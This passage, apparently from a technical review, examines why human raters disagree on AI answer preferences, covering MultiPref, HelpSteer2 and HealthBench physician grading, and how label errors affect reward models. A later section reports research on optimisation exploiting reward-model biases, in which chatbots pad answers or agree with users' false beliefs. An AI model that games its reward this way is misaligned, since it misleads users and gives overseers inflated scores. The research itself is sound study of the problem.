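Zhang and colleagues read disputed pairs to find out why people had disagreed. They counted a pair as disputed if people preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. That covered 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. After developing a list of ten causes on 100 disputed pairs from each dataset, three of the researchers applied it to 50 new pairs from each.

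They did not distinguish slips, guideline gaps and ambiguity, but most of their categories fit one of these better than the others:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example | Most likely kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one model describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | Ambiguity |
| Length | 38% | 44% | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | Ambiguity |
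| Format | 20% | 32% | A numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot | Guideline gap |
| Taste | 14% | 22% | Two bean recipes in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" | Ambiguity |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one more technical | Ambiguity |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | Whether to describe physical punishment for pets | Guideline gap |
| Ability | 4% | 4% | Whether to attempt a garbled sum or call it impossible | Guideline gap |
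| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | Guideline gap |
| Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% | A gentle or a blunt correction of a prejudiced question | Guideline gap |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | The wrong algorithm for a problem in number theory | Slip |

A developer could settle most disputes about refusals by deciding which requests the model should refuse and how. Similar decisions could settle some disputes about format. Disputes about length are harder to settle, because no rule could establish whether the person who asked about necklaces wanted 53 words or 356. Disputes about errors can also come from a gap in the guidelines, if both raters notice the mistake but disagree about how much it matters.

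The percentages add up to about 160% for each dataset because a pair could have several causes. Errors in an answer contributed to 14% of the disputes in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, or about 5% or 6% of all pairs in each dataset. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater mistakes.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the percentages suggest. The researchers inferred the causes from the requests and answers, which can't show whether someone clicked carelessly. Almost any two answers differ in length or format, so the researchers could nearly always find a plausible reason other than carelessness for a disagreement, even if it wasn't the real one. The analysts of the ASSESS CT experiment were likely to make the opposite mistake and blame the coder. Zhang and colleagues also disagreed with each other about the causes.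 When they compared their complete lists, kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

The number of disputed pairs also does not show that people hold different views. If four people judge each pair and each independently picks the wrong answer by mistake on 12% of pairs, at least one will disagree with the others on 40% of pairs, even if one answer is obviously better in every pair. The 11% of MultiPref pairs on which people strongly preferred opposite answers are better evidence of real differences, because a strong preference is less likely to result from indifference.

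Larger groups would help, but they are rare. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 among the datasets with several judgments per pair, and these have between three and five. If opinion is evenly divided on 10% of pairs, and the rest are clear but people make mistakes on them 12% of the time, four people will split two against two on 37.5% of the divided pairs and only 6.7% of the clear ones. But because there are nine times as many clear pairs, they will still account for about 60% of the even splits.

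### Judging the same pair twice

Asking the same person again gives better evidence about slips. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on a stored profile of the person. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

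They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better", compared with 59% for "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this gap could be due to chance. The 68% is also uncertain, and a switch from a preference to a tie counts as inconsistent.

If random slips caused all of this inconsistency, then people slipped on 20% of labels. At that rate, different people with the same preferences would also agree 68% of the time, which is within the range of the early projects. Much of the disagreement between raters could therefore come from each rater's own inconsistency. But nobody else judged these 75 pairs, so the experiment did not measure how much different people would disagree about them.

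The participants also had an advantage over most raters because they had asked the questions themselves and knew what they had wanted. They still changed their minds on about a third of the pairs. Some may have been careless, and others may have found the answers equally good or wanted something different three days later.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that human judgments were highly inconsistent when the order of the same two answers was reversed. But different people judged the two orders, so the result combines the effect of order with ordinary disagreement between people.

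In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose monitoring hired raters by showing them some pairs more than once, since a preference often has no true label to check it against. In their model, a rater either considers a pair carefully or chooses at random. A repeat test can detect random choices, but it can't distinguish them from honest uncertainty about two equally good answers. A rater who always chose the longer answer without reading either would also get a perfect score.

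Chatbot companies cannot require their users to repeat comparisons. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest taking the two answers from models of different quality and estimating how attentive users are from how often they choose the stronger model:

share of choices for the stronger model = 1/2 + attentiveness × (share an attentive user would choose − 1/2)

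Suppose a user chooses the stronger model 60% of the time. The user could be fully attentive, if attentive people prefer that model in 60% of cases, or could be paying attention only a fifth of the time and choosing at random the rest of the time, if attentive people always prefer it. Cai and Li therefore need a separate estimate of how often attentive people prefer the stronger model. Even with that estimate, a user with unusual tastes could look careless.

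### Changing the question or the instructions

How much raters disagree depends partly on the task. In HelpSteer2, weighted kappa was 0.389 for preferences calculated from two separate scores and 0.489 when people compared the answers directly. Subtracting one score from another combines the errors in both, which may explain part of the gap. People could also see differences that the scores were too coarse to record. When two answers had the same average helpfulness score, raters still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

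*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found that people agreed less when comparing AI-generated videos than when judging them one at a time. Five people labeled a set of videos both ways. They agreed 55% of the time when comparing two videos and 77% of the time when judging whether a single video passed or failed on a criterion such as physical plausibility.

The number of options accounts for much of this difference. Fleiss' kappa was 0.49 for single videos and 0.35 for comparisons, which implies chance agreement of about 55% and 30%, respectively. With two options, chance agreement in Fleiss' kappa cannot fall below 50%, so the comparison task must have had at least three, presumably including a tie. If chance agreement had been 55% in both tasks, a kappa of 0.35 would correspond to about 71% agreement. Agreement on pass-or-fail judgments would then still be higher, but by 6 percentage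 points rather than 22.

Lian and colleagues also contrast two earlier video projects. VideoScore used a scale with several levels, and Fleiss' kappa was below 0.1 in one of its trials. VisionReward used yes-or-no questions and reached about 89% agreement. Borderline cases may explain the low agreement on the scale, since two people can see the same flaw and differ only over whether it deserves a 3 or a 4. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the 89% is raw agreement, which can be high when nearly every answer on a checklist is "no".

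Simple questions also yield less information. Lian and colleagues treat all videos that pass as equally good, so their labels cannot show which of two acceptable videos people would prefer. The Swiss physicians who sorted diagnoses into 105 broad groups similarly gave up detail for simplicity.

Instructions and tools can help annotators without simplifying the question. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of help, then trained a reward model on each set. The starting model averaged 71.0 across a group of benchmarks.

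| What the annotators had | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for that pair, drafted by AI | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, including search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The protocol required annotators to search for evidence when they checked facts and to have an AI model run any code they were judging, but the annotators still made the final decision. These steps should mainly prevent slips, while the guidelines for each pair specify which qualities matter for that request.

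The gain from the full protocol is large enough to be convincing, but the gain from the guidelines alone is not. The guidelines improved on the result without help by only 0.7 points, and Liu and colleagues had found before the experiment that models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points. The benchmarks measure how useful the labels were for training, not how often people agreed. AI-drafted guidelines could have made annotators more consistent simply by giving them all the same opinion, as a shared code-suggestion tool can lead clinical coders to the same wrong code.

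## Physicians grading AI answers against written criteria

People who compare AI answers often have little written guidance on what makes one better. Physicians who grade medical answers against written criteria work more like clinical coders. Both are trained experts who decide which written descriptions fit a text, but the physicians' text is an AI's answer instead of a patient's record.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

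OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of medical AI, in May 2025. Rahul Arora and colleagues built it with 262 physicians. It has 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a user message for a model to answer. The physicians wrote a rubric, or list of criteria, for each conversation. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based evaluation, counts 48,562 criteria in total.

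Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two examples. An answer gains 7 points if it states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The grader decides only whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is then

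score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points available

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) shows how this works for a doctor's question about a patient with haemophilia, a clotting disorder. The patient is bleeding into a joint and losing blood pressure.

| Criterion | Points | Did the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the doctor to call for help in the first one or two sentences | 10 | No |
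| Fails to direct the doctor to emergency help | −10 | Yes |
| Mentions giving fluids | 7 | Yes |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | 8 | No |

The answer earned −3 of a possible 25 points, or −0.12, which Ravichandran and colleagues raise to zero. If another grader thought the answer had told the doctor to call for help in time, the first two rows would change and the score would be 17/25, or 0.68.

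Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" recur across many. OpenAI attached a consensus criterion to a conversation only if most of the reviewing physicians agreed that it applied.

### How often two physicians agree

OpenAI usually uses its model GPT-4.1 to grade answers. To check its grading, physicians also graded answers against the consensus criteria. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, OpenAI reported 55% to 75% agreement, both between physicians and between physicians and GPT-4.1.

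Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. A case is one answer paired with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, so two physicians agreed about 78% of the time. This is above OpenAI's range, probably because that range is for a different statistic, macro F1.

If two physicians use a label equally often, the label's F1 is the share of one physician's uses that the other also made. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The physicians chose "met" 77% of the time. In 100 typical cases, two of them would agree on "met" in 66 and on "not met" in 12. That gives an F1 of 0.86 (66/77) for "met" and 0.52 (12/23) for "not met", which average 0.69. Agnoli and colleagues found a macro F1 of 0.681 in a sample of 3,000 graded examples.

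When one physician decides that an answer fails a criterion, another agrees only about half the time. Because physicians mark most criteria as "met", chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance, is only about 0.38.

In the same sample, GPT-4.1's macro F1 with the physicians was 0.707. The model therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but this does not show that its grades were correct.

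### Dividing up the variance

Borgohain and Mariathas recorded each judgment as 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", then modelled it as a sum:

judgment = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + remainder

Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in judgments, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. A typical physician's rate of choosing "met" was about 7 percentage points from the average, and a typical criterion's rate was about 17 points from it.

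Two physicians can choose "met" equally often but for different answers, which is called pattern noise, so the low figure for leniency does not show that physicians shared the same standards. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for each physician's personal reading of each criterion, it accounted for about half of the variance previously attributed to the criteria. Some physicians may therefore have had their own consistent interpretations of the same wording, as coders do when a guideline has a gap.

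Borgohain and Mariathas treat the whole 81.8% as pattern and occasion noise, but part of it comes from differences between the answers, because the model has no term for how good an answer is. Even if physicians agreed on every case, some variance would be left over, since some answers meet a criterion and others do not. For labels of 0 and 1, the variance due to disagreement within cases is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement can therefore explain at most about 61% of the variance, so at least a quarter of the 81.8% must come from differences between answers that the physicians agreed about.

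### Middling answers and missing context

Most of the features that Borgohain and Mariathas tested were weak predictors of which cases would divide physicians. The choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, and no two medical specialties differed significantly. The quality of the answer and the clarity of the user's question were better predictors.

Physicians disagreed most about answers of middling quality. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of judgments that were "met". Disagreement was 1.9% where this share was above 94%, and 38.5% where it was below half. The relationship is partly circular, because if two physicians grade a case and half of their judgments are "met", they have disagreed by definition. When Borgohain and Mariathas left the case itself out of the quality measure, quality still predicted disagreement but explained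 only 3% of the variance. The group below half includes both bad and middling answers, so its high rate does not show how often physicians disagree about clearly bad ones.

A Chinese study, *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), supports the finding without relying on this measure. Two groups of physicians graded the same 2,750 answers, each against 30 yes-or-no criteria. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro F1, ranged from 0.706 to 0.837, depending on which AI model had written the answers. Cases with low agreement often involved plausible answers that left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. One physician could give credit for the implication while another required an explicit statement.

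Borgohain and Mariathas studied the effect of unclear questions using uncertainty labels that physicians had assigned in a separate exercise. Uncertainty is "reducible" when it comes from missing context or unclear phrasing, which the user could correct, and "irreducible" when it comes from medicine itself, for example when the evidence does not show which treatment is best.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio |
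|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The odds of disagreement were 0.280/0.720, or 0.39, for questions with reducible uncertainty and 0.132/0.868, or 0.15, for questions with no uncertainty. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.55. An odds ratio of 1.01 means almost no difference, but the confidence interval runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so a modest effect is still possible.

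Real medical uncertainty did not divide the physicians, who were grading answers rather than choosing treatments. Two physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that an answer describes the evidence as mixed. The average disagreement in the table, 19.2%, matches HealthBench's rate for its theme of responding under uncertainty, so the labels probably cover only that theme. Medical uncertainty might matter more for criteria that require a particular treatment.

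The disagreement came from what the user had left out rather than from gaps in medical knowledge. Missing context makes a case ambiguous, just as a patient record is ambiguous when it does not show which condition the doctors mainly treated. The result therefore does not show that ambiguity is unimportant.

### Whether the limit on agreement is structural

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the limit on agreement is "largely structural", because answer quality and reducible uncertainty each explain only about 3% of the variance in disagreement. But a cause can explain little variance and still have a large effect. If physicians disagreed on 10% of one half of the cases and 35% of the other half, knowing which half a case belonged to would explain only 9% of the variance, even though disagreement would be 3.5 times as likely in the second half. Most of the variance would remain because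 nobody could predict which cases within each half would divide the physicians.

Clearer questions could prevent about 500 of roughly 1,640 disagreements, or nearly a third, if missing context and unclear phrasing caused the whole difference between 28.0% and 13.2% in the table. The benefit could be smaller because the comparison did not adjust for the criteria. Questions with missing context may have had criteria that are harder to apply, such as whether the answer asked for the right details.

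The data also cannot show how much of the unexplained disagreement comes from random slips and how much from stable differences of opinion, because exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases and nobody graded the same case twice. If every case had a right answer, random slips on about 13% of judgments could produce all the disagreement in HealthBench, and no feature of the cases would predict the slips.

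Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge this problem and suggest that random inconsistency might account for 20% to 40% of the remainder. They base this range on a study of pathologists who examined the same breast biopsies twice. When the diagnosis was atypia, a borderline finding, the pathologists repeated it only 53% of the time. Reading a biopsy is a different task from grading an answer, so the study is a reason to have physicians grade the same answers twice, but it doesn't measure how consistent they would be.

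Stable differences between raters are easier to see in a study of psychiatrists. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers about mental health on eight five-point scales. Some consistently gave higher ratings than others, by as much as 1.69 points. Although they all used the same rubric, their reliability was only 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect. They disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm.

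In interviews, one psychiatrist prioritized safety, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third prioritized the person's cultural background. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreements reflect different clinical philosophies rather than measurement error. Random slips could not easily produce such consistent gaps, but no psychiatrist rated the same answer twice, so an unknown part of the disagreement could still come from individual psychiatrists rating inconsistently. The interviews do not rule this out, because people can give a coherent reason for a rating they would not repeat.

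### Whether narrower criteria raise agreement

When graders rate a broad quality on a five-point scale, they have to decide what counts and how much. Reese, Haimes and colleagues instead wrote seven yes-or-no questions about AI answers to people with symptoms of psychosis, including whether the answer challenged the person's delusion (*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, 2026). Two raters agreed with a kappa of 0.80, far higher than the psychiatrists' reliability, although the two statistics are not directly comparable.

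The questions were easier partly because graders did not have to judge whether challenging a delusion was wise. Reese and colleagues had already decided, with advice from clinicians, that it was unsafe. A psychiatrist who disagreed could still answer "yes, it challenged the delusion". Narrow criteria can move a dispute from the graders to the people who write the criteria, where agreement between graders will not reveal it.

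Narrower criteria did not clearly improve agreement in a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), two physicians graded answers against criteria written for individual conversations. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgments, slightly less than the 78% for HealthBench's recurring criteria. Kappa was higher, at 0.51, because "met" and "not met" were more evenly balanced, which lowered chance agreement. When the points were added up, the two physicians' scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.235 on a scale from 0 to 1.

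Hisada and colleagues also found mistakes in the original HealthBench rubrics. One rubric deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. Another both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for the same advice to stop a medication, because several physicians had contributed criteria without reconciling them. Graders who agreed on what an answer recommended could therefore still give it the wrong score.

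Outside medicine, experts have reached both moderate and very high agreement with narrow criteria. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) asked professionals in law and finance to write yes-or-no criteria that each tested one thing and that most readers would apply in the same way. Other experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid, but experts still disagreed about whether answers met them. When two experts graded AI answers to 101 tasks, their average kappa was only 0.589.

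*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) also used yes-or-no criteria, for reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Two further experts regraded 1,127 answer-criterion pairs, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.912. Many criteria asked whether a report stated a particular fact, such as that breaching a fund's liquidity policy could harm its credit rating. Reviewers had also marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. Either the factual criteria or the review could explain the high agreement, but the project did not test them separately.

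More direct comparisons give mixed results. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a 2026 study by Mallinar and colleagues in which agreement improved when narrow yes-or-no criteria replaced broad rating scales. The new criteria were narrower and also had fewer possible answers, so either change could have helped. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people who graded student answers agreed less on individual criteria than on the overall score. Errors on separate criteria can cancel out in a total, so this result doesn't show that broad questions are easier to judge.

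Criteria can also miss what makes an answer good. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers assessed them. When the lawyers scored documents against detailed criteria, the one meant to be better scored higher 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. When they chose between two documents, they preferred the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time.

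The documents meant to be better were usually longer, and about two-thirds of the advantage that direct comparisons had over guessing was associated with length. The lawyers may have been rewarding length itself or the extra detail that came with it. On individual criteria, documents meant to differ in quality received the same points about three-quarters of the time. The AI model had made the documents differ in qualities such as depth of analysis and handling of nuance, which a list of required points can easily leave out.

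## What different kinds of label error do to a reward model

People will label some AI answers wrongly, whatever method they use to judge them. A reward model can learn well despite many random errors, but a smaller number of errors in the same direction can mislead it, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't help.

### Random flips

Suppose that a share p of people prefer answer A to answer B, and that each person accidentally records the wrong choice with probability e. A label for A comes either from someone who prefers A and records it correctly or from someone who prefers B and slips:

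share of labels for A = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If slips cause all the disagreement among raters who agree 77% of the time, the slip rate e is about 13%. A preference that 95% of people hold would then appear in 83% of the labels, and the score gap that best fits the labels would fall from 2.9 to 1.6.

The order of the two answers survives. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

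share of labels for A − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

As long as the error rate e is below one half, most labels will favour the answer that most people prefer. But errors multiply that answer's lead by 1 − 2e, and chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. A developer therefore needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to detect the lead as it would with error-free labels. That is 1.8 times as many at an error rate of 13% and 3.4 times as many at 23%.

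Experiments with artificial errors are broadly consistent with this. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a test with 300,000 labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones. The results still followed the trend predicted by the theory, though slightly less closely, and the paper suggests that more comparisons would average out the noise.

Wu (*Aligning to Illusions*, 2026) reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and trained reward models of two sizes on the results. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% reversed and fell to chance at 50%. The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers shrank much sooner, halving at about 16% reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy doesn't reflect this because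 it measures only whether the preferred answer scores higher, not by how much.

Wu then had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers. The model trained with half its labels reversed chose no better than chance, yet the score it gave its chosen answer kept rising as the number of candidates grew. The score rose because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two, even when the scores are unrelated to the answers' quality. A developer who watches only the reward model's scores could therefore wrongly conclude that the answers are improving.

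A little noise may help some models. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that a rubric-based reward model performed best with 10% to 20% of its labels flipped, possibly because the noise kept it from relying on superficial patterns. In Wu's results, however, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. Length is easy to detect, so a model may still learn to use it when noise obscures subtler differences.

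### Errors that lean one way

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers of similar quality, and one answer in each pair is 100 words longer. Careful readers would choose the shorter answer 60% of the time, because the extra words add little. Hurried raters take length as a sign of effort and choose the longer answer 70% of the time. The score gap should be 0.41 in favour of the shorter answer, but a reward model trained on the hurried raters' labels learns a gap of 0.85 in favour of the longer one.

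The 95% confidence interval for this gap runs from about 0.4 to 1.3 with 100 labels and from 0.80 to 0.89 with 10,000. The extra labels narrow the interval around the wrong value. A majority vote also reinforces the error, since a panel of 11 such raters would choose the longer answer 92% of the time. The same problem occurs in hospitals when coding favours the better-paid diagnosis.

### How optimisation finds the errors

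The hurried raters saw answers that differed by 100 words, but a chatbot in training can add 500 words of padding. If the reward model's bonus for length keeps growing at the same rate, that padding adds 4.2 points to the score, enough to raise an answer's predicted chance of being preferred from 50% to 99%. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, so the chatbot moves towards answers that the reward model scores too highly.

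Random errors can also make some answers' scores too high, and training will favour those answers. But these errors in the scores shrink as the number of labels grows, whereas the effect of a shared preference for length does not. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes such a bias as "harmless to read and unsafe to optimize against". In its experiments, the trained model made its answers longer or shorter, whichever the remaining bias rewarded, but neither change made them more correct.

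The effect can be large. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary training against a reward model doubled the average length of answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or pieces of words). Rescaling the rewards to discourage padding kept the average at 1,178 tokens. The model's benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so most of the added length was unnecessary.

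Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse another bias, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They start from the standard formula for an ideally trained chatbot:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, and β is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief 20% of the time before optimisation, and the reward model scores agreeing answers one point higher than corrections. After optimisation, the chatbot will agree 40% of the time at β = 1 and 83% at β = 3. The reward model's error is the same in both cases, but stronger optimisation increases its effect on the chatbot's answers.

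Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions from an existing test of this tendency, in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. As the reward model chose the best answer from a larger number of candidates, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on these questions and less often on the others.

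This is good evidence that the reward determines the direction in which a chatbot changes. It is weaker evidence about human raters, because the experiment measured the reward models' scores and did not trace them back to individual labels.

### Groups that want different things

People can also give conflicting labels without making any errors, because they want different things. A standard reward model still combines their preferences into one score for each answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, these scores rank answers by their average win rate against all the others. This is the same ranking that a voting rule called the Borda count produces.

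When the Bradley–Terry model fits the data as well as it can, the average win rate it predicts for each answer matches the actual one. An answer with a higher score also has a higher predicted win rate, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by wins. Random slips at a uniform rate pull every win rate towards one half by the same proportion, so they don't change that order.

Suppose 100 people compare a detailed, a medium and a short answer to a medical question. Of these people, 51 prefer more detail to less, 39 prefer less to more, and 10 like the medium answer best and the detailed one least.

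| Answer | First choice of | Wins against the other two | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 51 people | 51% against medium, 51% against short | 51% |
| Medium | 10 people | 49% against detailed, 61% against short | 55% |
| Short | 39 people | 49% against detailed, 39% against medium | 44% |

The medium answer gets the highest score, although only 10 people rank it first. A majority would choose the detailed answer over either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of the Borda count.

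The medium answer may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the result depends on which answers the developer includes. Without the short answer, the detailed one would win by 51 to 49. A chatbot that matched its level of detail to each user's preference could do better than one that gave everyone the same answer.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for university. If 80% choose the answer that omits the grants, the reward model learns to omit them, even if the other 20% badly need the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons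 alone, however many there are.

Different instructions can divide raters in the same way. In HH-RLHF, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the reward model's training data did not include which instruction applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, and one trained on the harmlessness labels did so 3.7% of the time. A model trained on both did so 25.1% of the time, a compromise that reflected neither group's preferences.

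### Correcting for random errors

If a developer knows the flip rate, a change to the training penalty can undo its average effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this version:

corrected penalty = [(1 − e) × penalty for the label − e × penalty for the reversed label] / (1 − 2e)

Averaging over correct and flipped labels cancels the terms for the wrong label and leaves the penalty a clean label would have produced. This restores the size of the score gaps but doesn't recover lost information, so the developer still needs the extra labels.

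The correction can do harm if the minority did not make a mistake. Suppose 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B. A developer who assumes a flip rate of 20% would calculate that 83% prefer A, and the score gap would rise from 0.85 to 1.61. The formula would treat much of the minority's preference as noise.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies symmetric losses, which do not require a known flip rate. The penalties for a label and its reverse always add up to the same constant, so uniform random flips rescale the average penalty without changing which scores minimise it.

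Real flip rates vary from pair to pair, so Pan and colleagues designed a method that does not assume a single rate. It compares each label with the model's predictions for similar answers and leaves out the labels that fit worst. After the team had flipped some training labels, the method reduced the average squared error on one safety dataset from 0.089 to 0.057, while the best competing method reached 0.062. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when errors follow a regular pattern that resembles a real preference. For example, if most raters favour long answers, the method may leave out the labels of more careful raters.

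Having several people label each pair also reduces random error. If each person is wrong 13% of the time, the majority of three is wrong only 4.6% of the time. But by the sample-size formula, three labels on one pair improve a reward model less than one label on each of three pairs. Repeated labels are more useful for finding pairs that people disagree about.

### Why artificial noise is easier

Most of these experiments add random flips to existing labels and treat the originals as correct. Real errors are less evenly spread and may already be in the labels used for testing. In Wu's experiment, a reward model trained on the original HH-RLHF labels judged the chosen answers, so the test could not reveal mistakes in those labels.

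Where label errors fall can matter as much as their number. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels at random, the smaller reward model changed its preference on 20% of the test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the smallest score gaps changed 40%, and reversing the 30% with the largest gaps changed 23%. The difference between the last two results is surprising, because a model should learn the most from the clearest pairs, so both results need replicating. If they hold, experiments with random flips understate the damage from real errors, which are probably most common on close pairs.

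Some researchers do test patterned errors. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) describes a method that did better than other noise-tolerant methods, both when labels were flipped at random and when they were flipped to favour shorter answers. But the pattern was simple and artificial, whereas real raters may favour length, confidence and agreement at the same time.

In their work on Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs did not improve their reward model, while adding checked pairs did. If the only errors in the unchecked labels had been random flips, that much extra data should have helped. Performance rose further when they reversed the labels that their checks had rejected and put those pairs back into training, so many of the rejected labels were probably wrong. However, the 12 million pairs did not originally have human labels, so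 the result is weak evidence about how human errors are distributed.

### Keeping disagreement in the training data

A soft label records the share of people who preferred each answer, such as 70%, instead of only the winner. This preserves the division of opinion, but a Bradley–Terry model can represent it only as a smaller score gap between the answers. The model therefore can't distinguish two similar answers from two very different answers that appeal to different people.

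Variance-aware reward models give each answer a mean score and a standard deviation, which measures how widely people's valuations of it vary. The probability that people prefer A is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(SD of A² + SD of B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference in means of 0.52 with a combined spread of 1 gives 70%, but so does a difference of 1.05 with a spread of 2. As Fang and colleagues point out, doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot fix the scale.

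Fang and colleagues solve this with two extra labels per answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. For example, if an answer has an 84% chance of exceeding a threshold of 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding a threshold of 1, the only normal distribution that fits has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The method outperformed other reward models on four datasets with divided preferences. But the extra labels came from AI judges and existing reward models, which may have their own biases.

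Siththaranjan and colleagues used predicted disagreement to make a reward model more cautious. Their model estimated a distribution of scores for each answer. When they ranked answers by the low end of that distribution instead of its average, the share of jailbreaks on which the model scored the harmful answer higher fell from 32.1% to 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. Ranking by the low end makes sense for safety, where one group's strong objection may deserve extra weight. For ordinary questions, it could favour bland answers that nobody dislikes.

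Ordinal feedback records how strongly each person prefers an answer, for example "slightly better" or "much better". This helps a model distinguish close pairs from clear ones, even when each pair has only one rater. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained a model to learn how large a score gap each phrase represents. On a standard benchmark it made 282 errors, compared with 433 for a plain Bradley–Terry model. Its errors were also 87% smaller on average, but the two models' scores may be on different scales, so the error counts are easier to interpret.

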